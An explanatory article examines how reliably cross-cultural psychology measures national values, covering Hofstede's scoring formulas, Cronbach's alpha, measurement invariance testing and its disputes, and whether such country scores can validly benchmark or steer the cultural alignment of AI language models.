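# How well cross-cultural psychology replicates, and whether it can guide the alignment of AI models

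## What cross-cultural psychology measures and what AI developers want from it

Cross-cultural psychology is the study of how people's values, moral judgements and habits of thought differ between societies. Researchers give people in many countries the same questions or tasks, average the answers within each country and compare the averages. The result is often a country score, a single number that places a country on a scale such as individualism. Managers and consultants have used these scores for decades. More recently, AI researchers have used them to judge whether a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, fits the culture of the people who use it.

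Most of the material comes from three bodies of work. Dimension frameworks rank whole countries along a few scales. The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede published the best-known one in 1980, using surveys of employees at the computer company IBM. A rival framework, the Inglehart–Welzel map, places countries on two axes using data from the World Values Survey, which polls nationally representative samples about every five years.

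Moral foundations theory sorts moral concerns into a few kinds, including care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Psychologists measure how much weight people give to each with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ). Its 2023 successor, the MFQ-2, covers six kinds.

The WEIRD critique is an objection to how psychologists choose the people they study. Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan argued in 2010 that the field had drawn conclusions about humanity from samples that were mostly Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic. Researchers still dispute how much psychological effects vary with culture. *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* (Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues, 2024), which Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan helped write, disputes a finding that culture made little difference.

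### From one answer to a country score

Psychologists cannot observe individualism directly, so they infer it from answers to several questions. They call something inferred this way a construct, the questions items, and the set of items a scale. The current instrument for Hofstede's dimensions is Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013), or VSM 2013. In item 04, for example, respondents picture an ideal job and rate how important it would be to "have security of employment", from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5 (of very little or no importance).

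Suppose a nurse in an invented country, A, circles 2. The researcher averages the nurse's answer with everyone else's in the sample and gets, say, 1.8. Three other items go through the same step: item 01 on time for personal or home life, item 06 on interesting work, and item 09 on having a job that family and friends respect. With the item weights that Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, take from the VSM manual, the country score is

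Individualism = 35 × (m04 − m01) + 35 × (m09 − m06) + C

where m04 is the country's average on item 04, and so on, and C is a constant. Since 1 stands for the greatest importance, a country whose people care little about job security has a high m04 and therefore a higher individualism score. Caring a great deal about personal time also raises the score, because m01 is then low.

If country A's averages are 1.8 for item 04, 1.9 for item 01, 2.6 for item 09 and 1.7 for item 06, its score before the constant is 35 × (−0.1) + 35 × 0.9 = 28. If country B has the same averages except for 2.1 on item 04, job security, it scores 38.5. A difference of 0.3 on one question therefore changes the individualism score by 10.5 points. But in a sample of 377 people, the median size in Gerlach and Eriksson's study of 57 countries, changing one of the nurse's answers from 2 to 3 would move the score by less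 than 0.1 points.

*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the constant as a number that moves scores into a desired range. A score of 60 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other countries for which researchers used the same constant and similar samples. This is easy to forget because the scores are free to download. *Dimension data matrix* (2015), a page on Hofstede's website, lets researchers use scores on all six dimensions without asking permission, but strongly advises them to read the 2001 edition of Hofstede's main book first.

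### Reliability, validity and the size of a difference

Tavakol and Dennick (2011), in *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha*, define reliability as an instrument's ability to measure consistently, and validity as the extent to which it measures what it is intended to measure. A vocabulary quiz that gives each pupil the same mark every week is reliable, but it may still be a poor measure of intelligence if the marks depend mostly on schooling. A quiz whose marks vary at random cannot measure intelligence either. Tavakol and Dennick therefore treat reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity.

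Much of the evidence consists of correlations. A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to +1 and expresses how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. Squaring it gives the share of variation that the two sets have in common, which is 36% for a correlation of 0.6 but only 4% for 0.2. Correlations don't reflect overall level, so adding 20 points to every country's score on one measure leaves that measure's correlation with any other unchanged.

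Researchers can check reliability by giving people the same test twice. More often they compute Cronbach's alpha, which needs only one sitting and reflects internal consistency, or how strongly the items of a scale vary together. In the version that *Statistical power as a function of Cronbach alpha of instrument questionnaire items* gives, alpha depends on the number of items, k, and the correlation between them, r:

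α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the four items on a scale have an average correlation of 0.5, alpha is 2 / 2.5 = 0.80. If the average correlation is 0.1, alpha drops to 0.31. Researchers commonly want an alpha of at least 0.70, which requires an average correlation of about 0.37 on a four-item scale.

Alpha rises with the number of items in a scale. Twenty items that correlate at only 0.1 reach an alpha of 0.69, so a respectable alpha does not prove that a scale measures one thing. Tavakol and Dennick add that an alpha above 0.90 may mean that the items are the same question reworded. They also point out that alpha depends on the sample, so researchers should calculate it for each new sample rather than rely on a published value.

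For country scores, the relevant alpha is the one calculated between countries. Gerlach and Eriksson had 22,863 respondents, but this alpha uses only the national averages, which gave them 57 data points per item. The four individualism items had an alpha of 0.04. By the formula above, the average correlation between the items across countries was about 0.01, which is almost zero.

Neither r nor alpha gives the size of a difference between two groups. For that, researchers use the standardized effect size d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of individual answers within each group:

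d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / standard deviation

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If answers to the job-security item have a standard deviation of 0.9 in both invented countries, the gap between 2.1 and 1.8 gives a d of 0.33. If the answers also follow a bell curve, a random person from B would give a higher number than a random person from A about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. The same gap was worth 10.5 points in the country score, so a difference that looks wide on a chart of countries can be slight between two people.

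### Three questions inside "does it replicate?"

People who say that a cultural difference "replicates" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one does not settle the others.

Researchers who say that a cross-cultural finding replicates may mean that the difference between countries reappears in new data. Hofstede argued in 2013 that testing this requires matched samples, "similar in all measurable respects except their nationality", such as teachers compared with teachers. He said that new samples usually reproduce the differences between countries but should not be expected to reproduce the published scores. His example was "In for a surprise", a study in which Oliver Fischer and Ahmad Al-Issa gave an Arabic version of his questionnaire to 329 students from seven Arab societies at the University of Sharjah. The students' averages differed from the scores that Hofstede had derived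 from IBM's staff in the region around 1970. Hofstede replied that students and IBM employees are not comparable, and that only a match would have been surprising.

The point about samples is sound, but unless everyone agrees beforehand which samples count as matched, a defender of the scores can blame the sample for any failure. Gerlach and Eriksson therefore set numerical thresholds for how well a measure should correlate with other measures of the same dimension, treating a correlation above 0.60 as adequate and one below 0.40 as inadequate. National averages on the job-security item alone correlated at 0.20 with the published individualism scores.

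The scale may also measure different things in different countries. People may rate job security as vital where layoffs are common, because they lack it, and take it for granted where the law protects jobs. The averages would then differ because of labour law, but the difference would be counted as individualism. Scores can also be distorted by how people habitually answer surveys. The VSM formula offers some protection because it subtracts one item from another, so if people in one country rate everything 0.3 points more important, their individualism score does not change. Subtraction does not help if a translated phrase has a stronger meaning in one language than in another. That fault would reappear in every new survey, so a difference can replicate and still be an artefact. A scale that measures the same thing in every country has what psychologists call measurement invariance, which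 they test for in increasingly strict steps.

Finally, people may mean that the score predicts something beyond the questionnaire. All four individualism items concern an ideal job, but a high score is usually taken to mean that people in that society look after only themselves and their immediate families. To support that interpretation, researchers have to show that the answers about jobs correlate with behaviour in families, and that national wealth doesn't fully explain the correlation. Gerlach and Eriksson warn that the common interpretations of Hofstede's dimensions go far beyond what the items measure.

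Asking these questions separately makes a failure easier to diagnose. Gerlach and Eriksson reasoned that if the items were inconsistent but the scale still reproduced the old country scores, researchers could fix the scale by removing or replacing the items that didn't fit. If the scale was consistent but matched only the more recent country scores, the more likely explanation would be that cultures had changed.

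### Two uses in AI

AI researchers use the term "cultural alignment", which *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) defines as the degree to which a model's behaviour reflects common beliefs within a culture about what is desirable and proper. The idea has two practical uses.

One use is benchmarking, in which researchers put survey questions to a model and compare its answers with those of people in a given country. For example, *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compared four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with World Values Survey respondents on 101 questions.

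Researchers have also given the VSM items to AI models. Sukiennik and colleagues told ten models to answer as "an average person" from each of 20 countries and ran the replies through Hofstede's scoring formula. Hofstede insisted on matched samples, such as IBM employees or students, which have no obvious counterpart among models. Studies also handle the formula's constants differently. Sukiennik and colleagues rescaled their results to run from 0 to 100 like the published scores, whereas Khan and colleagues set every constant to zero. Such choices partly determine how far a model appears to be from a country. The people who build these tests also haven't usually checked them as psychologists would. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviewed fourteen earlier instruments and found that only three came with reliability statistics.

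The other use is to set a model's behaviour by region. Governments want this, and developers have begun to respond. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says that AI should speak in local languages and accents, respect local laws and reflect "cultural norms and values". It does not identify a survey or index as the source of those norms. OpenAI allows localization to affect language or tone, but not the substance or balance of facts. The company is piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia with local curricula and teaching methods. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (2026) describes a reported project with the Abu Dhabi company G42 to fit the chatbot to the dialect, culture and law of the United Arab Emirates.

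Researchers have also used survey positions as targets. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) altered the internal computations of three small models and tuned the strength of the change to bring each model as close as possible to the World Values Survey position of Denmark, India, Mexico or Vietnam.

Setting a model's behaviour requires much stronger evidence than benchmarking it. A benchmark with rough scores can still be useful if it ranks models correctly. Didenko and colleagues found that the ranking of models held up across roles, topics and languages even when absolute scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale. But a developer who tunes a model to a country's position needs an accurate measure of that position, because any error in it carries over to the model.

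Developers also have to infer more from country scores. Wedgwood and colleagues compared answers to a survey question with a population's answers to the same question, which hardly required a construct. A developer who sets a tutoring or advice service by country score assumes that answers about an ideal job or the importance of religion carry over to conversations that no survey covered. That assumption holds only if the score predicts something besides survey answers, and for models the early evidence is poor. Didenko and colleagues cite work by Kovač and colleagues in which the values that models expressed correlated below 0.3 with what the models did in a donation task. Steering can also have side effects, as when Dang and colleagues pushed a model along one axis of the Inglehart–Welzel map and it moved along the other as well.

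A benchmark compares a model with a population, but a regional setting applies the population's average to each user, including the many who do not resemble it. Even Geert Hofstede's son, Gert Jan Hofstede (2018), pleaded with readers in *VSM 2013 now also in Slovenian* to spread the message that Hofstede's questionnaire, the VSM, "is *not* an individual-level questionnaire".

Even if developers could measure a country's views perfectly, they would still have to decide whether a chatbot should adopt the majority view on subjects such as religion or the role of women when it talks to people there. Wedgwood and colleagues measure how far prompts move models towards national opinion, but take no position on whether that movement is desirable.

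## Testing whether a questionnaire means the same thing in every country

Hofstede's matched samples make the people in a comparison alike, but a badly translated question would still produce a difference between perfectly matched groups. Researchers test for measurement invariance to catch such errors. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2022) point out in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* that invariance means scores are comparable, though not necessarily equal. Two countries may score far apart on an invariant scale, or get the same score on a faulty one because the fault hides a real difference.

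### The model behind the test

Most tests of invariance start from a factor model, which treats each answer as partly the product of the construct and partly the product of the item:

answer = intercept + loading × construct + error

Leitgöb and colleagues use attitudes towards immigration as their example. Respondents say how far they agree that immigrants should be welcome, should get support on arrival and should receive encouragement to come. The loading is the amount by which an answer rises when the underlying attitude rises by one unit. The intercept is the answer to expect from someone whose attitude sits at zero. The error term covers everything else that affects a single answer, such as a misread word, and it averages out to zero over many people. For a whole country, that leaves

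average answer = intercept + loading × average construct

Researchers observe only people's answers. A country's average on an item may be high because its people hold the attitude more strongly, or because the item has a higher intercept or a different loading there. To tell these explanations apart, researchers check whether one set of intercepts and loadings can account for the answers in every country.

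### Configural, metric and scalar invariance

The weakest level, configural invariance, requires only that the same items reflect the same construct everywhere. The loadings and intercepts may differ between countries. Researchers fit the model in all the countries and use two indices to judge how well it reproduces the answers. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model with a baseline in which the items are unrelated. Fischer and Karl (2019), in *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R*, give 0.95 as the mark of a good fit, with 1 being perfect. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the remaining misfit, so lower is better, and it penalises complex models. Researchers have traditionally accepted values up to 0.08, though some simulations suggest a limit of 0.06.

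A scale fails at this level if, for example, its items reflect one construct in Canada and two in Japan. If it passes, researchers can use the same items in each country, but they still cannot compare any numbers.

For metric invariance, each item must also have the same loading in every country. A one-point rise in an answer then stands for the same rise in the construct everywhere. Researchers refit the model with the loadings forced to be equal and check how much worse it fits. They once relied on a chi-square test, but in large samples it rejects models over trivial differences. They now usually count a fall in CFI of more than about 0.01 as failure, and some also use a rise in RMSEA of more than 0.015.

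According to Leitgöb and colleagues, metric invariance allows researchers to compare how the construct relates to other variables, such as whether attitudes to immigration change with age by the same amount in Germany and the United States. Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023), in *Why full, partial, or approximate measurement invariance are not a prerequisite*, argue that the comparison also requires age to affect the answers only through the attitude. If older people react differently to the word "welcome" for reasons other than their attitude to immigration, the comparison is inaccurate even though the loadings match.

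Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts. On the standard view, researchers can compare country averages only if it holds. They test it in the same way, by forcing the intercepts to be equal and checking whether CFI falls further by more than about 0.01.

These thresholds are conventions. Fischer and Karl warn that the indices can penalize scales with high loadings, so a more reliable scale appears to fit worse. They also wish more researchers would conclude that a comparison is not meaningful when the test fails, instead of making it anyway.

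Few psychologists test for measurement invariance. Maassen, D'Urso and colleagues (2023), in *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science*, found 929 comparisons in 96 articles with open data, and the original researchers had tested invariance for only 4% of them. Maassen and colleagues then ran 174 tests themselves. Only 26% reached scalar invariance, and 58% failed at every level. Their sample included comparisons between experimental groups and between time points, so these are not failure rates for comparisons between countries. But invariance also fails in large international surveys. *Can We Compare Attitudes Towards Crime Around the World?* (2023) reports no overall invariance for a World Values Survey morality scale across 44 countries.

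### What unequal items do to a comparison

Suppose a scale has four items with answers from 1 to 5, and each item has an intercept of 1 and a loading of 0.8. Countries A and B have the same true mean of 2.5, so every item should average 1 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 3.0 in both. But in B, a looser translation makes items 3 and 4 easier to agree with, which raises their intercepts by 0.4.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Scale average |
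|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Country B | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.2 |

Country B now scores 0.2 higher although its people are no different. If scale scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, the gap is a small effect (d = 0.25). Larger samples do not remove it. With 1,000 people in each country, the standard error of the gap (its typical chance variation from sample to sample) is only about 0.04, so the gap would be highly significant in an ordinary test.

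A test of scalar invariance would detect the fault, because no single difference in the construct can raise two items by 0.4 and leave the other two unchanged. But if the translation had raised all four intercepts by 0.4, the scale would have passed, because the test only detects bias that differs between items. The spurious gap would then be 0.4, the same as a true difference of 0.5 in the construct would produce (0.8 × 0.5).

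Unequal loadings distort real differences between countries. Suppose all the intercepts are 1 again, and the true mean is 2 in A and 3 in B. With loadings of 0.8 throughout, the scale averages are 2.6 and 3.4, a gap of 0.8. If items 3 and 4 have loadings of only 0.4 in B, its average drops to 2.8 and the gap to 0.2. The size of the distortion also depends on the true means. If they were 3 and 4, still 1 apart, the same unequal loadings would give both countries an average of 3.4.

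### Why items work differently

Translation is the most obvious reason an item might not mean the same thing in every country. Fischer and Karl give the example of the depression item "I feel blue". In a language where blue has nothing to do with mood, a literal translation would hardly reflect depression, so its loading would be close to zero. A translation that keeps the meaning but sounds milder would instead raise the intercept, because more people would agree with it. Sometimes the wording is fine but the concept itself differs between countries. *Measuring Cross-Cultural Supernatural Beliefs with Self- and Peer-Reports* raises this possibility for belief in the supernatural.

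Response styles are habits of answering that have little to do with the content of the items. People with an acquiescent style tend to agree with any statement. If agreement raises the score on every item, acquiescence raises all the intercepts together, and the invariance test may miss it. Researchers can guard against this with reverse-coded items, for which agreement lowers the score. Other people choose answers near the midpoint. If everyone in a country moved each answer halfway towards the midpoint, all the loadings would halve, and opinions there would seem milder and more uniform than they are.

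The reference-group effect arises when people rate themselves by comparison with those around them. *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* (Heine, Lehman and colleagues, 2002) illustrates this with height. If men average 5'8" in one country and 6'0" in another, a man of 5'9" in the first will feel rather tall, while a man of 5'11" in the second will feel rather short. If both rated their height from 1 to 7, the shorter man would give himself the higher rating. Heine and colleagues argue that people rate their independence or their loyalty to a group in the same way. The more two cultures differ, the more their standards differ too, so more of the real difference disappears from the ratings.

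Scholars of Japan widely regard Japanese people as more collectivist than North Americans, but questionnaires do not consistently show this difference. Of 76 published comparisons between East Asians and North Americans on individualism or collectivism, 42 went in the expected direction and 34 in the opposite one, which is no better than chance. Yet when Heine and colleagues showed a standard 23-item scale to 14 academics who specialized in Japan, the majority view matched the expected direction on every item.

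The study tested this explanation with 27 Canadians who had taught English in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada. Each person filled in the scale three times: once as normal, once comparing themselves with "most Japanese" and once comparing themselves with "most North Americans". On the normal version, the expected pattern explained about 3% of the variation in answers. It explained 31% when people compared themselves with the other culture, and it reversed when they compared themselves with their own.

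People who compare themselves with "most Japanese" may be repeating a stereotype. Heine and colleagues therefore looked at earlier data from 1,280 people in Canada and 551 in Japan, none of whom had been told whom to compare themselves with. Canadians scored higher than Japanese on independence, as expected, but also on interdependence, where Japanese were expected to score higher. Within Canada, where people presumably share a standard, those of European descent scored higher on independence and lower on interdependence than those of Asian descent. Japanese people who had spent time in the West also scored higher on independence and lower on interdependence than those who had not. These differences within countries were small, at 4% of the variation or less, and people who go abroad may differ from those who stay. But the expected pattern appeared within each country and not between them,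 which would be odd if standards were the same everywhere.

Kusano and Jami (2025) dispute the effect in *What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* They reasoned that if people judged their social status only against their compatriots, average self-rated status would be unrelated to national wealth. In two international surveys, it rose strongly with wealth. This rules out the idea that comparison with compatriots removes all differences between countries, at least for status. Heine and colleagues had not claimed that it does. They described social comparison as one influence on self-ratings among several. Wealth is also easier to judge across borders than independence is, because people see foreign living standards on television but rarely learn how often foreigners defer to their families.

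### Partial and approximate invariance

When a scale fails the exact test, researchers can discard the faulty items or try a less strict model. Under partial invariance, they let some loadings or intercepts differ between countries and base the comparison on the rest. A common rule requires at least two loadings and two intercepts to be equal across countries.

In the four-item example, researchers who freed the intercepts of items 3 and 4 would get the correct gap of zero. But they couldn't tell from the averages alone which items to free, because items 1 and 2 could just as well be the faulty ones, with intercepts that are too low in B. If they freed those two instead, they would conclude that B was 0.4 points higher.

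Alignment optimization automates the choice of which items to treat as invariant. The software first fits the model with separate loadings and intercepts for each country. It then searches for the country means that leave most items almost invariant and concentrate the differences in a few. This works well when a few items function very differently across countries and the rest do not. If two items imply a gap of 0 between countries and two others imply a gap of 0.4, the method has no basis for choosing between them.

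The Bayesian approach instead allows every item to differ a little. Researchers specify in advance how much loadings and intercepts may vary between countries. With a variance of 0.01, for example, about 95% of the differences should lie within 0.2 of zero. They then use a posterior predictive p-value to check whether data simulated from the model resemble the real data. A value near 0.5 indicates an excellent fit, and researchers usually reject a model with a value below 0.05. Because this method spreads the differences over all the items, it would put the gap in the example near the middle, at about 0.2.

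*Measurement invariance of the moral vitalism scale across 28 cultural groups* is an example of such an analysis. Moral vitalism is the belief that good and evil are real forces that can act on people. The researchers gave the scale to 3,202 students in 28 countries. The original eight-item model failed in many of the countries, so they dropped the three reverse-coded items and continued with the other five.

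Even the shorter scale failed the exact tests. When loadings were held equal across groups, CFI fell by 0.045 and RMSEA rose by 0.034, far beyond the usual limits. Letting two loadings differ between groups reduced the changes to 0.011 and 0.013, which the researchers accepted conditionally as partial metric invariance. Partial scalar invariance failed: in the best version, RMSEA rose by 0.022, reaching 0.096, a poor fit. They then used the Bayesian approach, allowing small differences in all loadings and intercepts, but the posterior predictive p-value was practically zero. When they allowed larger differences in the intercepts of three of the five items, it reached 0.061, just above the threshold, and they concluded that researchers can compare averages across all 28 groups.

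That reading is generous, because the model only narrowly passed. More usefully, the country means from the accepted model correlated at 0.99 with those from the exact scalar model the researchers had rejected, so the exact model's failure hardly mattered for ranking these countries. The agreement does not validate the ranking, though, because both models used the same five items, all worded in the same direction. The researchers say that without reversed items, the scores probably include some acquiescence, a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. If that tendency was stronger in some countries than in others, it would have affected both sets of means.

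### The dispute over failed tests

If only scalar invariance justified comparing averages, researchers would have to give up many published country rankings. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Invariance?*, argue that this would be a mistake. They have a stake in the matter, since they include both political scientists the Inglehart–Welzel map is named after.

They argue in part that a test can fail because answer scales have end points, although methodologists often take a failure as proof that people in different countries understood the questions differently. Suppose half the people in a country say yes to one question and 95% say yes to another. Even if everyone who says yes to the first also says yes to the second, the correlation between the two cannot exceed 0.23. In a country where half the people say yes to each, it could reach 1. The answers could therefore be strongly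 correlated in the second country and only weakly in the first, even if everyone understood the questions in the same way.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, answer that factor models designed for ordered answer categories can recover strong relationships between items even when averages lie near the end of the scale. The arithmetic therefore shows that a failed test is ambiguous, especially when researchers treat a short answer scale as continuous, but it does not show that people understood the items alike.

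Welzel and colleagues also argue that failing an invariance test has little practical effect, because scores from scales that fail still relate to other variables as theory predicts. Welzel (2016), in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, had already complained that scholars reject constructs for lacking internal coherence despite their "meaningful, important and powerful" links to outside outcomes. Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *The mismeasure of culture*, similarly would judge a measure of culture by how well it predicts group-level outcomes. They trace invariance testing to worries about fairness in high-stakes decisions about individuals, such as those based on selection tests.

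Meuleman and colleagues object that correlating country scores with an outside outcome assumes that the scores are comparable. If ten countries had identical values, but people in poorer countries agreed more readily with survey statements, a scale made up entirely of statements endorsing traditional values would correlate with poverty. Many theorists would expect that correlation, even though the countries' values did not differ. Fischer, Karl and colleagues make the same point in *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias*, but agree that researchers can mislead themselves by applying factor models to unsuitable data.

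*The mismeasure of comparability*, a commentary on the article by Kusano and colleagues, supports the objection with a simulation. Unequal intercepts generally made correlations between countries weaker and less stable. They inflated the correlations when the bias ran in the same direction as the construct and suppressed them when it ran the other way. A strong correlation with an outside outcome is therefore good evidence that a score can help predict that outcome, but it does not show that a 10-point gap reflects a difference in values. Meuleman and colleagues also give two examples in which violations of invariance substantially distorted the conclusions. These examples show that such distortion can happen, but not how common it is, and in the moral vitalism study the ranking barely changed.

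The two sides also disagree about what a value scale is. In the factor model, the construct causes the answers, so the items should rise and fall together. Welzel and colleagues treat value scales as formative, meaning that the items add up to the construct, as income and education add up to social status. Items in such an index need not correlate, so failing a test that requires them to is weak evidence against the index. Meuleman and colleagues reply that Welzel and colleagues give too little theoretical reason for treating values this way and overlook that a formative index is harder to validate. Welzel and colleagues answer both sets of critics in *Against the Mainstream*, where they stand by their claim that non-invariance is an arithmetical artefact.

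Robitzsch and Lüdtke reject the requirement on more general grounds. They argue that researchers can state the average difference between two countries over a fixed set of items, even if the difference is larger on some items than on others. Doctors can likewise state a medicine's average effect even if it helps some patients more than others. Dropping the items that function differently across countries may make the comparison worse, because those items may measure part of the construct. Partial invariance can also leave researchers comparing Poland with Germany on one set of items and Poland with Austria on another.

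Robitzsch and Lüdtke add that when a scale has only a few items, no statistical test can settle which correction is right. The four-item example gave a gap of 0, 0.2 or 0.4 depending on the method, and all three answers fit the same averages. This undermines the claim that a scale becomes trustworthy once it passes an approximate test. Raw comparisons are not always sound either, and Robitzsch and Lüdtke still expect researchers to establish by other means that translations are equivalent.

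They suggest treating disagreement between items as an additional source of uncertainty. In the example, B's lead over A is 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.4 on the four items. If the items are a sample of those researchers might have used, the average lead of 0.2 has a standard error of about 0.12, three times the 0.04 from sampling people. The gap, which seemed beyond doubt with 1,000 respondents per country, would then no longer be clearly different from zero.

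## Hofstede's dimensions

Hofstede's country scores came from a questionnaire that nobody had designed to compare cultures.

### From IBM's staff surveys to six dimensions

IBM surveyed its employees around the world in 1967–69 and again in 1971–73. According to *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (2022), 116,000 people in 40 countries took part. Hofstede, who worked for the company, noticed stable differences between countries in the answers to some questions. He then picked the items for his dimensions from a much longer list. As Gerlach and Eriksson report, Hofstede and his collaborator Michael Minkov freely admitted that IBM's questionnaire had not been written "for the purpose of reflecting international differences in value patterns".

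For his 1980 book, Hofstede included a country only if it had at least eight respondents in at least four of seven occupational groups, such as managers or system engineers. He later relaxed the rule and added ten countries with samples of 56 to 132 people. Komisarof and Akaliyski (2025), in *New developments in Hofstede's Individualism-Collectivism*, point out that the remaining scores come from later replications or from the "informed estimates" of experts, so the scores in the table do not all come from one survey. Some are based on very few respondents. For the Arabic-speaking region, Hofstede pooled respondents from seven countries, 79 from the earlier survey round and 62 from the later one.

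Hofstede derived four dimensions from the IBM data. The fifth, long-term orientation, came from a survey that psychologist Michael Harris Bond's team designed with the help of Chinese academics. Minkov developed the sixth, indulgence, from World Values Survey data. All six describe societies, and Hofstede warned against applying them to individuals.

| Dimension | What people usually take a high score to mean | Main source of the scores on Hofstede's website |
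|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Less powerful people accept and expect inequality of power | IBM surveys |
| Individualism | People look after themselves and their immediate families | IBM surveys |
| Masculinity | Society prizes achievement, assertiveness and material success | IBM surveys |
| Uncertainty avoidance | People feel uncomfortable with ambiguous situations | IBM surveys |
| Long-term orientation | Society encourages thrift and education as preparation for the future | World Values Survey, 2005–2009 |
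| Indulgence | Society lets people freely enjoy life and have fun | World Values Survey, 2005–2009 |

The original items, like today's, were much narrower than these descriptions. The individualism score contrasted six things people might want from a job. Employees who stressed personal time, freedom in how they did their work and challenging tasks counted as individualist. Those who stressed training, good physical conditions such as ventilation and lighting, and full use of their skills counted as collectivist. The only item that mentioned family, on having time for "personal or family life", counted towards individualism. As with job security, people may care more about ventilation and training where they lack them, so the scale may partly have reflected how rich a country was.

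At the country level, the original scales were internally consistent, with an alpha of 0.84 for the three power distance items and 0.77 for the six individualism items. Gerlach and Eriksson suspect that these figures are partly due to how Hofstede chose the items. Anyone who searches a long questionnaire for questions that vary together across 40 countries will find some, and their alpha will be high in the data used to select them, so new data provide a fairer test.

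### McSweeney's attack and Hofstede's defence

In 2002 the management scholar Brendan McSweeney published a critique of Hofstede's model, subtitled "A triumph of faith – a failure of analysis". In *Dimensions do not exist*, Hofstede (2002) replied that most of the critique repeated three familiar objections: that surveys cannot measure culture, that one company's subsidiaries cannot represent whole nations, and that the IBM data were out of date.

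Hofstede answered the first objection by saying that surveys should not be the only method. He answered the second by saying that he had measured differences between countries, not the countries themselves. If IBM's staff in Sweden and Mexico are unusual in the same way, this does not affect the difference between their scores. While teaching at a business school in Lausanne from 1971 to 1973, he had also given 17 questions to 362 managers from about 30 countries, none of them from IBM, and the major country differences reappeared. Since all the managers answered in English, translation could not have produced the pattern.

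This check is a good answer to the charge that the differences were peculiar to IBM, but it covered only 362 managers from 30 countries, or about 12 per country, so it could show only the largest differences. It also assumes that IBM's staff were equally unusual in every country. Komisarof and Akaliyski doubt this because the employees were mostly educated and middle class, which is average in France but would put someone in roughly the top 5% of society in India.

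Hofstede's main defence was the number of outside measures that correlated with his scores, from national income to aid spending. He counted about 90 significant correlations in the 1980 edition of his book and more than 400 in the 2001 edition, and complained that McSweeney had not mentioned them. The count is less impressive than it seems, because with 40 countries a correlation of 0.31 is already statistically significant, although the two measures then share only about 10% of their variation. National wealth is also related to many social statistics, so any score that tracks wealth will correlate with many of them too.

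McSweeney also accused Hofstede of treating national culture as the single cause of what people in a country do. Hofstede denied this, writing that a correlation might reflect a cause, an effect, a circular process or a hidden third factor, and that in many practical cases economic or political explanations made culture "redundant". McSweeney (2013) returned to the point in *Fashion founded on a flaw*, arguing that the questionnaires contain no observations of behaviour, so no analysis of them can show that values cause behaviour. People in Germany all drive on the right, for example, but no shared value is needed to explain that. McSweeney is right that the data cannot prove causation, but a ranking of countries can be accurate even if nobody knows what produced it.

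Hofstede regarded dimensions as constructs that researchers should keep only as long as they help to explain and predict what people do.

### How the current questionnaire turns answers into scores

Hofstede revised his questionnaire several times, and since 1994 every dimension has had four items. The VSM 2013 formula for individualism, shown earlier, gives each of its four items a weight of 35. The one for power distance uses two different weights:

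Power distance = 35 × (m07 − m02) + 25 × (m20 − m23) + C

Each dimension has its own constant C. The power distance score rises when people care little about being consulted by their boss (item 07) but a lot about having a boss they can respect (item 02). It also rises when they say subordinates are often afraid to contradict the boss (item 20) and when they agree that nobody should have two bosses (item 23).

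With weights this large, a half-point change on any one individualism item moves the score by 17.5 points, about the gap between Canada (80) and Finland (63) in the table of Hofstede's scores reproduced in AFS-USA's *Hofstede’s Dimension Values Around the World*. If four items each shift by just under half a point, all pushing the score the same way, it moves by 66 points, the published gap between the United States (91) and Saudi Arabia (25).

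Small samples therefore produce very noisy scores. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) reports that the questionnaire's instructions require at least 20 respondents per population, while Gerlach and Eriksson give 50 as the recommended number. If the answers to each item have a standard deviation of 0.9 and the four items are unrelated, the individualism score of a country with 20 respondents has a standard error of about 14 points, and the gap between two such countries has a standard error of about 20. With 50 respondents, the 14 points fall only to about 9.

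The constant C causes a different problem, because researchers choose it themselves and the survey answers give no reason to prefer one value over another. It can move scores into a convenient range, and *CulFiT* (2025) explains that it can also anchor new data to Hofstede's old dataset. Suppose someone surveys nurses in Nepal and gets 28 points for individualism before adding the constant. With C = 0, Nepal looks more collectivist than Japan, which has a published score of 46. With C = 50, Nepal scores 78 and looks about as individualist as the Netherlands, at 80.

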